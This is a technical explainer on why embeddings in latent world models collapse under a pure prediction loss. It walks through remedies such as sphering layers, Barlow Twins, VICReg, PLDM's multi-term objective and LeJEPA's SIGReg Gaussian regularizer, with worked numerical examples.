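# How embeddings trained for prediction collapse, and how sphering, contrastive and reconstruction terms prevent it

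## Learning an embedding to plan with, and why prediction alone can fail

A latent world model is a pair of neural networks, an encoder and a predictor, that an agent can use to predict the results of its actions without generating images. The encoder turns an observation, usually an image, into an embedding, a short vector of numbers that represents it. The predictor takes the current embedding and an action and estimates the next embedding. The agent can chain these predictions to try out long sequences of actions before it moves. A model that learns by predicting embeddings instead of pixels is called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

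The running example in this section is a planning task from *Latent representation prediction networks* (Hlynsson, Schüler and colleagues, 2020). It uses pictures of a toy car from NORB, a collection of photographs of small toys. The car stands on a turntable, and NORB has pictures of it from 18 directions and 9 camera heights, or 162 viewpoints under any one lighting. The agent receives a start picture and a goal picture. It can turn the turntable by 20 degrees either way or move the camera 5 degrees up or down, and it succeeds if it reaches the goal view in fewer than twice the minimum number of actions. Each picture has 9,216 pixels, and the paper's system, LARP, turns it into an embedding of between 8 and 96 numbers.

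Reducing 9,216 numbers to 96 is meant to discard much of the detail. *Equilibrium World Models* (2026) argues that a model that must forecast every detail of the next observation spends its capacity on things no decision depends on, while a model that forecasts only an embedding can leave them out. But nothing in the training rule identifies which details the agent will need.

### The prediction loss and the constant solution

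The training data are triples: a picture o, an action a, and the picture o′ that followed. The prediction loss is the mean, over all N triples, of the squared distance between the embedding of the picture that came next and the predictor's estimate of it:

L = (1/N) Σ ‖enc(o′) − f(enc(o), a)‖²

Here enc is the encoder and f the predictor, and training adjusts both to make L small. Because the encoder appears on both sides of the subtraction, training can lower the error either by improving the prediction or by changing the target. In a model that predicts pixels, the target is the recorded image, which training cannot change.

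The encoder can make prediction trivial by giving the same vector c for every picture. If the predictor also returns its input whatever the action, then f(c, a) = c and every term of the sum is ‖c − c‖² = 0. A squared error cannot go below zero, so no encoder, however informative, can achieve a lower error than this constant one. Hlynsson and colleagues point out this solution for their own system, and it also exists for later latent world models with far larger networks. It is called collapse, a term that also covers encoders that map different observations to nearly identical embeddings, as *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) defines it.

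*Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning* (2026) proves that any constant nonzero embedding also minimizes a loss based on the cosine of the angle between prediction and target, which ignores the vectors' lengths. A small training loss is therefore not evidence that the encoder has learned anything.

### Why training drifts towards it

The useless minimum is harmful because this loss has a downhill path towards collapse from almost any starting point.

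Suppose an encoder and predictor have reached a loss of 0.4, and we multiply every embedding by a factor s. We also change the predictor so that it divides its input by s, predicts as before, and multiplies the result by s. Every error vector is now s times as long, so the loss is s² times as large. With s = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.4 to 0.004 without the model learning anything. The two models produce the same plans, since dividing all distances by ten does not change which is smallest.

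Training can easily shrink the embeddings. The last layer of LARP's encoder is linear, so multiplying its weights and offsets by s scales the embeddings by s. The slope of s²L with respect to s is 2sL, which is positive whenever any error remains, so a small step towards smaller embeddings lowers the error. Boylan and Hokamp (2026) observe in *No Gaussian Required* that shrinking the embeddings also lowers the prediction error in current latent world models.

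The argument assumes that minimising the loss can change the target. If training treats enc(o′) as fixed at each step, no gradient shrinks the target, and whether the embeddings collapse depends on the training dynamics. In *Drive vs. Decay*, De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026) analyse such a procedure for linear networks near the point where all embeddings are zero. In each direction, one force pulls the encoder towards its target and makes the embedding grow, while another makes it decay. Training escapes from collapse in directions where the first force is stronger and falls back in where the second is stronger. The constant solution still has zero loss in their model, but whether training ends there depends on the data, the predictor and its starting weights.

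### Partial collapse and effective rank

An embedding rarely shrinks evenly across its dimensions. Suppose the car's embedding has two numbers, each with variance 1 across the pictures. The first, u, tracks the height of the camera, and the predictor estimates it with a mean squared error of 0.05. The second, v, depends on small details such as the headlights and encodes which way the car is facing. The predictor estimates v with an error of 0.6, so the total loss is 0.65. If the encoder replaces v with a constant, the loss falls to 0.05, but the agent can no longer tell the front of the car from the back.

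If v had been camera noise, dropping it would have been the benefit people hope to get from predicting embeddings. The loss cannot distinguish the two cases, because it depends only on how predictable a feature is.

The shrinking argument also shows which feature is lost first. Suppose u and v have separate scales, s and r, and the predictor adjusts to both. The loss is then 0.05s² + 0.6r², and gradient descent makes each scale decay at a rate proportional to its own error, so v shrinks twelve times as fast as u. When the spread of v has dropped to a tenth of the spread of u, v has lost about 92% of its original spread and u only 19%. This calculation is idealised, since the features in a real network also change as they shrink, but it explains why information that is hard to predict is most at risk of being lost.

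An embedding that still varies but has lost some directions, or some kinds of information, has undergone partial collapse. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, call the loss of directions dimensional collapse, as opposed to complete collapse. The usual measure of it is effective rank. Put the embeddings of many observations into a matrix, one per row, and compute its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which, once the mean has been subtracted, give the spread of the embeddings along each of their principal directions. Divide each by their total, so that pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ. Then

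effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The result lies between 1 and the number of dimensions. For two uncorrelated features u and v, it is 2 when their spreads are equal, 1.36 when v has a tenth of the spread of u, and 1.06 when v has a hundredth. Some papers, including *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026), instead use the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values. If these are normalised in the same way, the result is 1.06 when v has a tenth of the spread of u, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

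Multiplying all embeddings by 0.1 leaves every pᵢ unchanged, so effective rank does not detect uniform shrinking, and one has to check the overall spread as well. A higher effective rank is also not always better. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (Hu, 2026) compared several training methods with 32-dimensional embeddings. Two that penalise collapse directly had effective ranks of 25 to 32, but Hu's own method planned at least as well with 6 to 18. Another method, which relies on a slowly updated copy of the encoder, dropped to 1.6 on a pendulum task and still reached goals three steps away in 82% of trials. A low effective rank is a reason to check what the embeddings are missing, but it is not enough to tell whether the agent can plan.

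### How a planner uses the embedding

Latent planning means choosing the actions whose predicted final embedding is closest to the embedding of the goal image. This distance has to serve as a proxy for the number of actions left. If views only a few actions from the goal also have embeddings close to the goal embedding, then choosing actions that reduce the distance leads to the goal.

LARP does this with best-first search, which suits a small set of distinct actions. The search starts with a pool containing only the embedding of the start picture. In each round it removes the embedding nearest to the goal, runs the predictor on it once for every available action, and adds the results to the pool together with the actions that led to them. After a set number of rounds it returns the path to the embedding nearest to the goal found so far. The agent carries out one action, encodes the new picture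 and searches again, which limits the damage from prediction errors further along the path.

A robot arm, whose actions are continuous, has no such list to run through. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, use the cross-entropy method instead, which repeatedly samples and refines whole action sequences. It works as follows:

1. Draw 300 action sequences from a Gaussian distribution.
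2. Run the predictor along each sequence and score it by the squared distance from its final embedding to the goal embedding.
3. Keep the 30 best sequences and refit the mean and spread of the Gaussian to them.
4. Repeat, for up to 30 rounds, and use the final mean as the plan.

Boylan and Hokamp illustrate the refinement with a single number in the plan whose best value is about 0.7. Over the first rounds, its mean moves from 0 to 0.42, then 0.61, then 0.69, while its spread shrinks from 1 to 0.16. A number that doesn't affect the final distance keeps a mean near 0 and a spread near 1.

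After a complete collapse, all predicted embeddings and the goal embedding equal c, so all 300 sequences score zero and the choice of the best 30 is arbitrary. Best-first search also fails, because the embedding of its start picture already matches the goal's. After a partial collapse, the search still works along the directions that survive but can't detect differences along the others. Hlynsson and colleagues saw a similar error when they replaced an encoder trained on the task with VGG16, a general-purpose image network. Its embeddings captured the rough shape of a toy but missed finer detail, and the search sometimes ended at the view exactly opposite the goal.

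Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, report what happens when LeWorldModel loses its only protection against collapse, a term called SIGReg that pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution. The prediction error fell by more than four orders of magnitude, to about two millionths. Planning success fell on every task:

| Task | With SIGReg | Without SIGReg |
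|---|---|---|
| PushT (push a T-shaped block into place) | 92% | 2% |
| TwoRoom (walk through a door to a target) | 88% | 40% |
| Reacher (move a two-joint arm to a given pose) | 55.6% | 18% |
| Cube (move a cube with a robot arm) | 74% | 48% |

Most of these figures come from a single set of 50 trials, so the exact values deserve little weight, but the direction is the same everywhere. Boylan and Hokamp found a similar gap on TwoRoom over three training runs, with 28% success against 85.5%. The collapsed model probably contributed nothing to the 48% on Cube, since Boylan and Hokamp report that random actions also score 48% there because many trials start close to the goal.

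Min and colleagues trace the mismatch to what prediction and planning each require. The prediction loss measures agreement with the futures recorded in the data. A planner has to rank the outcomes of different action sequences from the same starting point, most of which never occurred. Collapse is the extreme case, in which agreement is perfect but the planner cannot rank the outcomes at all.

### Training fit, transfer and the proposed remedies

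Any remedy has to be tested for both training fit and transfer, and it may do well on one and badly on the other. Training fit here means planning success on objects whose pictures the encoder saw during training. Low prediction loss is not enough, because a collapsed encoder achieves the lowest loss of all. Transfer means planning success on objects the encoder has never seen, using the same encoder and predictor without retraining. Hlynsson and colleagues trained on nine toy cars and tested on a tenth, and later on toy soldiers and other figures. The remedy with the best planning results on a training car was not the best on the unseen car.

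Researchers have proposed five main remedies. The first is to constrain the statistics of the embeddings, for instance by requiring unit variance in every direction or a full Gaussian distribution, which a constant embedding cannot satisfy. The second, the contrastive approach, is to push apart the embeddings of observations that do not match. The third is to train a decoder to reconstruct the image from the embedding, so that the embedding has to keep enough information to do this. The fourth is to leave the embeddings unconstrained but limit how the prediction loss changes the encoder, by holding the target fixed, taking it from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, or not training the encoder on that loss at all. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) argues for the fifth, which is to require that the action connecting two successive embeddings can be recovered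 from them, because an agent that plans needs above all to know what its actions change.

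## The case for fixing the variance and correlations of the embedding: sphering and its successors

Requiring every coordinate to have a variance of one rules out a constant embedding, which has zero variance. This rule predates latent world models and comes from Slow Feature Analysis, which Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002) introduced to find slowly varying features in a fast-changing signal. When a toy turns in front of a camera, for example, single pixels jump between light and dark as edges pass over them, while the toy's angle changes smoothly. Wiskott (2003) traces the idea of learning from slowness to work from 1989 and the early 1990s.

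### From slow features to predictable features

Slow Feature Analysis looks for a function g whose outputs change as little as possible from one moment to the next. Schüler, Hlynsson and Wiskott (2018), in *Gradient-based Training of Slow Feature Analysis by Differentiable Approximate Whitening*, write the problem as

minimise ⟨‖g(xₜ₊₁) − g(xₜ)‖²⟩

subject to ⟨g(xₜ)⟩ = 0 and ⟨g(xₜ) g(xₜ)ᵀ⟩ = I

where xₜ is the input at time t, the angle brackets denote an average over time, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Without the second line, any constant g would be optimal. The zero-mean condition leaves zero as the only possible constant, and a feature that is always zero does not have the unit variance that the diagonal of I requires.

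Decorrelating the features matters too. Schüler and colleagues trained a linear model to extract six slow features from synthetic signals. Without constraints, the features collapsed to a noisy constant. With unit variance alone, the model found the slowest features several times over. When the features also had to be uncorrelated, it found six different ones, about as slow as those of the exact solution.

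The slowness loss is a special case of the prediction loss. If the predictor always outputs the current embedding, so that f(z, a) = z, the prediction error is the distance between successive embeddings. Predictable Feature Analysis, which Richthofer and Wiskott proposed in 2015, uses a better predictor. *Graph-based Predictable Feature Analysis* (2016) describes the method as a search for signals that an autoregressive process can predict, meaning one that estimates the next value as a weighted sum of earlier values. *PFAx* (2017) extended it to control. LARP uses a neural network as the predictor and includes the agent's action among its inputs, but it can keep the same constraint because the constant solution it must rule out is the same.

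Older versions of Slow Feature Analysis expanded the input with a fixed set of nonlinear functions, such as products of pairs of pixels, and then solved a linear problem exactly. Schüler and colleagues calculate that the quadratic expansion of a grey image of 180 by 90 pixels has more than 131 million dimensions. Training a deep network end to end avoids this expansion, but requires some way to satisfy the constraint at every step of gradient descent.

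### The sphering layer, step by step

The solution of Schüler and colleagues, which LARP adopts, is to build the constraint into the network. The last layer of the encoder takes the raw vectors h from the layer before it and transforms them so that their covariance is approximately I. This transformation is called sphering or whitening. For each batch of N images, the layer works as follows:

1. Subtract the batch mean from every h and compute the covariance matrix C = (1/N) Σ hhᵀ.
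2. Start from an arbitrary vector u, multiply it by C, rescale the result to length 1, and repeat. This is power iteration. It converges to the direction in which the batch varies most, and the length of Cu before rescaling converges to the variance λ in that direction. In the language of matrices, u is an eigenvector of C and λ its eigenvalue.
3. Replace C by C − λuuᵀ, which removes that direction, and run power iteration again to find the next one. This is deflation.
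4. When all directions are known, form the whitening matrix W = Σ uuᵀ/√λ and output z = Wh.

Suppose a two-dimensional embedding has the covariance matrix

C = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

Each coordinate has variance 2, and their correlation is 0.5. Starting from u = (1, 0), the first multiplication gives (2, 1), which becomes (0.89, 0.45) at length 1. The next steps give (0.78, 0.62), (0.73, 0.68) and (0.72, 0.70), approaching (0.71, 0.71), the diagonal along which both coordinates rise together. The variance there is 3. Deflation leaves [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]], and power iteration on this matrix finds the other diagonal, (0.71, −0.71), with variance 1. Therefore

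W = (1/√3) [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]] + [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]] ≈ [[0.79, −0.21], [−0.21, 0.79]]

Multiplying by W shrinks the embeddings by a factor of √3 along the first diagonal and does not change them along the second. The variance is then 1 in every direction, and the correlation is zero.

The layer also keeps the encoder from lowering the prediction loss by shrinking its raw vectors toward collapse. If the encoder makes them all ten times smaller, C becomes a hundred times smaller and W becomes ten times larger, so the output stays the same.

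Training accounts for this only if the gradient passes through W. The steps above use only multiplication, division and square roots, so standard software can differentiate them automatically. If W were held fixed when computing the gradient, shrinking the raw vectors would still appear to reduce the error. Training would keep shrinking them, possibly towards zero, even though the next batch's W would cancel the gain each time. Schüler and colleagues contrast their layer with SpectralNet, an earlier method that alternates between setting a whitening layer and training the network with that layer frozen.

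In their tests on distorted signals, end-to-end training reduced the features' average rate of change more than solving the problem one layer at a time did, by a factor of about 5 in a network of quadratic functions and about 200 in an ordinary neural network.

### What the constraint selects

Sphering changes what the prediction loss rewards. With d coordinates of unit variance, the total variance is always d. If the predictor is as good as possible, the error on each coordinate is the fraction of its variance that the current embedding and the action cannot explain. Writing Rₖ² for the fraction they do explain in coordinate k, the loss becomes

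L = Σ (1 − Rₖ²) = d − Σ Rₖ²

A sphered encoder can lower its loss only by choosing more predictable features. In the earlier example, an unconstrained encoder could cut its loss from 0.65 to 0.05 by keeping the camera height u and replacing v, the feature that depends on small details, with a constant. A sphered encoder must instead replace v with a feature that varies across the pictures and is uncorrelated with u. If it finds a feature of the car's rotation with an error of 0.2, the loss falls to 0.25 and the agent has more information about its position than before.

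There is some evidence that the resulting geometry suits a planner. Schüler and colleagues embedded 972 photographs of a NORB toy plane in three dimensions, using a whitening layer and a loss that pulled neighbouring views together. The views formed a cylinder, with rotation running around it and camera height along it, and 312 photographs held out from training fell in the right places. The held-out photographs showed the same plane, so the test did not cover new toys.

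A feature can also be predictable without being useful. In a data set with nine cars, a feature that identifies the car has plenty of variance, and it is perfectly predictable because no action changes it. But it does not help the agent reach a viewpoint.

### What exact sphering costs

Sphering gives every direction the same variance, including directions in which the encoder's raw output hardly varies. If the variance in some direction is 0.01, W multiplies the output in that direction by 1/√0.01 = 10. If half of that variance is camera noise, the sphered embedding has a noise variance of 0.5 in that direction, and the planner's distance gives the direction as much weight as the camera height. The number of dimensions therefore matters more than it would without the constraint, because an encoder that has no more predictable features to encode must still fill the remaining coordinates.

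The amplification may also hurt performance on new objects. Schüler and colleagues freeze the whitening matrix when they embed new data, so the network scales unseen objects using the variances of the training objects. If a direction had variance 0.01 during training but has variance 0.25 for a new car, the car's standard deviation in that direction is 5 after sphering instead of 1, and the direction can dominate the distance to the goal. This may be one reason why LARP's sphered encoder, the best of the three versions on a training car, had the largest drop in performance on the unseen one.

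C is also hard to estimate from a small batch. If the batch has fewer images than the embedding has dimensions, some directions have no variance, and 1/√λ is undefined for them. Schüler and colleagues therefore give the number of features as the minimum batch size. To relax this limit, they suggest mixing the current covariance with that of the previous batch, but warn that too much mixing would bias the gradient, since only the current batch's part depends on the current weights.

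Power iteration converges slowly when the largest eigenvalues are close together. In the example above, the error shrank by about a factor of three at each step because that was the ratio of the two eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.99, more than a third of the initial error remains after 100 steps. When the layer deflates C using an imprecise eigenvector, it leaves a residue in C. This residue matters most for the last directions, which have the smallest variances and which W amplifies most. Schüler and colleagues found that training became unstable with too few iterations.

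Hlynsson and colleagues blame this kind of instability for a drop in LARP's success on the training car from 94% with 64 dimensions to 41% with 96. The explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because the version with a decoder, which uses no power iteration, also did worse with 96 dimensions than with 64.

### Batch whitening

The later forms of this remedy come from image recognition, where there are no actions. The encoder receives two distorted versions of the same photograph, for example two crops with different colours, and is trained to give them similar embeddings. The embeddings can also collapse here, because a constant embedding makes all pairs agree. Researchers usually test the trained encoder by freezing it and measuring how well a linear classifier can recognise objects from its output.

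Ermolov, Siarohin and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, keep the exact constraint but replace power iteration with the Cholesky decomposition, a direct way to factor a covariance matrix. Their W differs from LARP's by a rotation, so distances between whitened embeddings are the same. They also tried standardising each coordinate without removing the correlations. The loss went to zero within 50 epochs, but the classifier reached only 68% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, compared with about 92% in their full experiments with whitening. As in the test with six slow features, unit variance alone allowed the coordinates to duplicate each other.

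They also had to deal with noise in W, which can vary a lot between batches. They divide each batch at random into groups with twice as many images as the embedding has dimensions (128 images for 64 dimensions on CIFAR-10), and whiten each group separately. Even if the true variance were 1 in every direction, random matrix theory predicts that the variances estimated from such a small sample would range from about 0.09 to 2.9. Sampling error alone would then cause whitening to scale some directions by 3.4 and others by 0.6. Drawing new random groups at each step at least prevents the same errors from recurring.

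### Penalties in place of the constraint

Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, drop the whitening matrix and penalise deviations from the desired statistics. They compute the correlation Cᵢⱼ between coordinate i of one version's embedding and coordinate j of the other's, across the batch, and minimise

L = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ²

A coordinate can have a correlation near 1 with its counterpart only if it varies between photographs and agrees between versions of the same photograph. The second sum discourages coordinates from duplicating one another. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the classifier's accuracy was 71.4% with both sums, 57.3% with only the first, and 0.1% with only the second, which is the accuracy expected by chance.

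A penalty can be used with batches too small for exact whitening. Barlow Twins applies its loss to 8,192 coordinates, yet trains with 2,048 images per batch and does nearly as well with 256. The sample covariance of a batch with fewer images than coordinates cannot equal the identity, but the penalty still has a usable gradient.

The practical advantages of penalties are better established than any advantage in accuracy. Zbontar and colleagues compare Barlow Twins' 73.2% accuracy on ImageNet with 66.3% for batch whitening. But Ermolov and colleagues report 72.6% for a version of whitening that takes four crops from each photograph and was trained for 400 epochs, compared with 1,000 for Barlow Twins.

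Barlow Twins still standardises every coordinate before computing correlations. In *VICReg*, Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021) point out that the embeddings can shrink before this step until they are constant to numerical precision. Their own loss, Variance-Invariance-Covariance Regularization, acts on the spread directly. For a batch Z of n embeddings with d coordinates, the variance penalty is

v(Z) = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, γ − √(Var(zʲ) + ε))

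where zʲ contains the values of coordinate j across the batch, γ is the target standard deviation, set to 1, and ε = 0.0001 prevents numerical problems. The covariance penalty is

c(Z) = (1/d) Σᵢ≠ⱼ C(Z)ᵢⱼ²

the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix, divided by d. The full loss adds both penalties, for each of the two batches of embeddings, to the mean squared distance s between matching embeddings:

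ℓ = λ s(Z, Z′) + μ [v(Z) + v(Z′)] + ν [c(Z) + c(Z′)]

In a latent world model, the prediction loss takes the place of s.

The variance penalty needs its square root to prevent collapse. Suppose a coordinate has shrunk to a standard deviation of 0.01. The variance changes at a rate of 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 with respect to the standard deviation, so a penalty on the variance itself would have a weak gradient. The square root changes at a rate of about 0.7, which rises to 0.995 at a standard deviation of 0.1. Bardes and colleagues explain that without the square root, the gradient fades as the coordinate shrinks, and the embeddings collapse.

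### What a penalty permits

VICReg's variance penalty applies only when a coordinate's standard deviation is below 1, whereas sphering sets the spread of each coordinate to an exact value. For the covariance [[2, 1], [1, 2]], the variance penalty is zero because both standard deviations are above 1, and the covariance penalty is (1² + 1²)/2 = 1. A covariance of [[4, 0], [0, 1]] incurs neither penalty.

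The floor can also give way. Return to u and v, with errors of 0.05 and 0.6 at unit spread, and let the encoder scale v by a factor r. With equal weights on the prediction error and the variance penalty, the part of the loss that depends on r is

0.6r² + ½(1 − r)

which is smallest at r = 0.5/1.2 ≈ 0.42. The same calculation for u leaves it at full spread, because its error is too small to make shrinking worthwhile. The encoder keeps v but at less than half the spread of u, so v has about a sixth of u's weight in squared distances. Exact sphering forbids this compromise. If v is mostly noise, the penalty has done the planner a favour. If v is the only feature that tells the front of the car from the back, it has made an important difference harder to detect.

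How far v shrinks depends on the weights. Doubling the weight on the variance penalty raises r to 0.83, and at weights of 2.4 or more v keeps its full spread. The size of the embedding can matter too. The formulas sum the squared error over coordinates but average the variance penalty, so the same weights allow more shrinking in a larger embedding. The pseudocode in *VICReg* averages both, which removes this dependence.

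With badly chosen weights, a penalty does not even prevent complete collapse. Bardes and colleagues tested several combinations on ImageNet:

| Weight on agreement (λ) | Weight on variance (μ) | Weight on covariance (ν) | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 1 | collapse |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | collapse |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | collapse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | collapse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 68.1% |
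| 50 | 50 | 1 | 68.3% |
| 25 | 25 | 1 | 68.6% |

The covariance penalty cannot prevent collapse by itself, because constant coordinates have zero covariance. It can even encourage collapse, since shrinking the embeddings is an easy way to reduce the penalty. The exact weights hardly matter within the range that works, and Bardes and colleagues also obtained excellent results on three smaller data sets with the weights they used for ImageNet.

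Coordinates can satisfy the constraint or the penalties and still be redundant. If θ is the angle of the turntable and all angles are equally common, then √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ and √2 sin 2θ have zero mean, unit variance and no correlations, so they satisfy the sphering constraint exactly. But all four depend only on θ and carry no information about the camera height. VICReg addresses this in part with an expander, an extra network that maps the encoder's output to 8,192 coordinates before the loss is applied. Decorrelating many nonlinear functions of the output reduces dependencies that correlations between the original coordinates would miss.

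This gap also limits the claim that decorrelation preserves information. Zbontar and colleagues interpret their loss as a proxy for the entropy of the embeddings, assuming the embeddings are Gaussian. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Variance-Invariance-Covariance Regularization* (Shwartz-Ziv, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) relates VICReg to maximising mutual information, also under explicit assumptions, and derives a bound on how well its embeddings serve later tasks. Jointly Gaussian coordinates are independent if they are uncorrelated, so *Radial-VCReg* (2026) also pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian.

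### PLDM and the problem of many weights

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, brought VICReg's penalties into a latent world model called PLDM, short for Planning with a Latent Dynamics Model. They trained it on recorded movements of a point through two rooms and through small mazes. The encoder embeds the first image of a sequence, and the predictor then runs forward for up to 16 steps from the recorded actions alone. The full objective is

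L = L_sim + αL_var + βL_cov + λL_time-var + δL_time-sim + ωL_IDM

The table gives each term's meaning, its value after a complete collapse, and its weights for one of the two-room data sets and for the mazes with five training layouts.

| Term | What it measures | After complete collapse | Weight, two rooms | Weight, mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_sim | squared distance between predicted and actual embeddings, summed over the steps | zero | 1 | 1 |
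| L_var | shortfall in the spread of each coordinate across the batch | near its maximum | 4.0 | 35.0 |
| L_cov | squared covariances between coordinates | zero | 6.9 | 12.0 |
| L_time-var | shortfall in the spread of each coordinate over time within a sequence | near its maximum | 0.25 | 3.0 |
| L_time-sim | squared distance between successive embeddings | zero | 0.75 | 0.1 |
| L_IDM | error of a small network that recovers the action from two successive embeddings | variance of the actions | 1.0 | 5.4 |

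Three of the six terms are at their minimum when the encoder has collapsed, so the other three have to outweigh them. L_var and L_cov come from VICReg, used here without an expander. Some features, such as the identity of the car, vary across the batch but never within a sequence, so Sobal and colleagues added L_time-var to encourage the encoder to represent what changes. L_time-sim, the slowness loss of Slow Feature Analysis, opposes L_time-var. Together they favor an embedding that changes over the course of a sequence, but in small steps. L_IDM, the inverse dynamics term, encourages the encoder to keep information that reveals the action.

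The common complaint about this objective is that its five adjustable weights are hard to tune. Trying five values of each in every combination would take 3,125 training runs, and a good value for one weight can depend on the others. Sobal and colleagues used ten different combinations of weights for 18 data sets from the same two rooms, which supports the complaint. When the share of non-random movements rose from 2% to 8%, δ fell from 0.72 to 0.24 and ω rose from 0.5 to 1.5. In the mazes, α was about nine times as large as in the two rooms. Some of that difference may be due to the size of the embedding, which has 512 numbers in the two rooms and 12,168 in the mazes.

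However, the chosen weights do not show how much tuning was necessary, or how much lower the success rate would have been with a single compromise. The five smallest two-room data sets, from 634 to 81,250 transitions, share one combination. Tuning is still a burden for anyone with a new task, because a bad choice cannot be detected from the prediction loss and each combination may need a planning test. LeWorldModel, by comparison, has only one such weight to set, that of SIGReg.

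## The case for prescribing the whole distribution: Gaussian embeddings

Embeddings can have unit variances and no correlations and still be redundant, as the four functions of the turntable angle were. In a simpler example, each embedding has two numbers. The first, x, follows a standard Gaussian, and the second is x or −x with equal probability, so their product averages to zero and they are uncorrelated. Sphering and VICReg's penalties would both leave these embeddings unchanged, even though they all lie on two crossed lines and the second number adds only a sign to the information in the first.

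Balestriero and LeCun use an X-shaped distribution of this kind in *LeJEPA*, which proposes prescribing the whole distribution of the embeddings instead of just its variances and covariances. Adding penalties on higher moments, such as skewness, would not be enough, because they prove that matching any finite number of moments can still leave the wrong distribution. The gradients also become larger and noisier as the order of the moment rises. Their target is an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same variance in every direction.

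### Why a Gaussian

Someone trains an encoder, freezes it, and then fits a simple model to predict some quantity y from the embeddings. Nobody knows y in advance, so Balestriero and LeCun argue for this target by looking for the distribution that keeps the error low for the worst possible y.

Ridge regression predicts y as a weighted sum of an embedding's coordinates and penalises large weights. If the strength of the penalty is a tenth of the number of examples, the regression recovers a fraction v/(v + 0.1) of the contribution of a feature with variance v. When an embedding has two features with variance 1, it recovers 91% of the contribution of each. If the same features have variances 1.9 and 0.1 instead, the total variance is unchanged, but the regression recovers 95% of the first contribution and 50% of the second. This uneven embedding is slightly better if y depends on the first feature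 and much worse if y depends on the second, so a worst-case criterion, which compares 91% with 50%, favours the even embedding.

Balestriero and LeCun also prove that, without the penalty, equal variances make the fitted weights as certain as possible. This matters less than it may seem, because rescaling the features doesn't change the predictions of ordinary least squares.

Linear models require only equal variances, which sphering already provides. The argument for a Gaussian shape comes from models that predict y at a point by averaging the labels of nearby embeddings. Where the density slopes, more of the neighbours lie on the denser side, which biases the average. For a small neighbourhood, the squared bias is proportional to the Fisher information J, which measures how steeply the logarithm of the density changes. Among distributions with the same total variance, the isotropic Gaussian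 has the smallest J, though sometimes only narrowly. In one dimension with variance 1, J is 1 for the Gaussian, 1.10 for the logistic distribution, which is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails, and 2 for the sharply peaked Laplace distribution.

The theorem assumes that the encoder is frozen, that nothing is known about the later tasks, that the total variance is fixed, and that the embeddings have a smooth density over the whole space. For kernel methods, which weight neighbours by distance, the Gaussian minimises only an upper bound on the bias. The assumption about later tasks doesn't hold for a planner, because we know from the start that it will use the embedding to measure distances to a goal.

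Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, give an argument that does concern planning. Suppose the true state of the world is a vector s of independent standard Gaussian variables, which a camera turns into images by some unknown function. From one moment to the next, the state changes according to

s′ = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ lies between 0 and 1. The encoder has as many outputs as s has variables. Training pulls successive embeddings together while keeping their distribution a standard Gaussian. The best possible encoder then recovers s exactly, apart from a rotation or reflection. Any nonlinear distortion would cost it something, because a feature that is linear in s has a correlation of ρ between successive moments, while a purely quadratic one has ρ² and a purely cubic one ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and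 0.73. Rotations preserve distances, so a planner that scores outcomes by distance chooses the same actions as it would with the true state.

This is a better reason for a planner to care about the distribution, but it favours Gaussian embeddings less than it appears to. Klindt and colleagues note that their proof uses only the whitened covariance of the embeddings, so exact sphering would work as well. The theorem needs the true state of the world to be Gaussian, and they prove that no other distribution of that state guarantees linear recovery within their class of worlds. Neither a turntable's angle, which runs in a circle, nor a position between walls is Gaussian.

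### SIGReg, step by step

It is hard to test directly whether a batch of vectors with 192 coordinates is Gaussian, but easy to test a list of single numbers. SIGReg, short for Sketched Isotropic Gaussian Regularization, replaces the hard test with many easy ones. For a batch of N embeddings z, each training step does the following:

1. Draw M random directions u, each a vector of length 1.
2. Project the batch onto each direction, which gives N numbers hₙ = zₙ·u.
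3. Compute the empirical characteristic function of these numbers, φ(t) = (1/N) Σ exp(i t hₙ), for a range of values of t. Its real part is the average of cos(t hₙ) and its imaginary part the average of sin(t hₙ).
4. Compare φ(t) with exp(−t²/2), the characteristic function of a standard Gaussian, using the Epps-Pulley statistic

   T = N ∫ |φ(t) − exp(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt

   where w(t) is a bell-shaped weight.
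5. Average T over the M directions and add the result to the loss.

The code in *LeJEPA* uses w(t) = exp(−t²/2) and approximates the integral with 17 values of t between −5 and 5. With this weight and a batch of 128, T averages about 1.06 if the embeddings are Gaussian. If they have all collapsed to zero, φ(t) is 1 everywhere and T is about 52.

The X-shaped distribution shows why the directions have to be random. Its projection onto either axis is exactly Gaussian, so T averages 1.06 there too. Projecting onto a diagonal sends half of the embeddings to zero and spreads the other half out by a factor of √2. The variance is still 1, but T rises to about 7.5.

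Testing projections is justified because two distributions are identical if their projections match in every direction, a result known as the Cramér-Wold theorem. For a unit vector u and a scalar t, the characteristic function of the full distribution at tu equals that of the projection onto u at t. Every vector can be written as tu, so the projections together determine the full characteristic function, which in turn determines the distribution.

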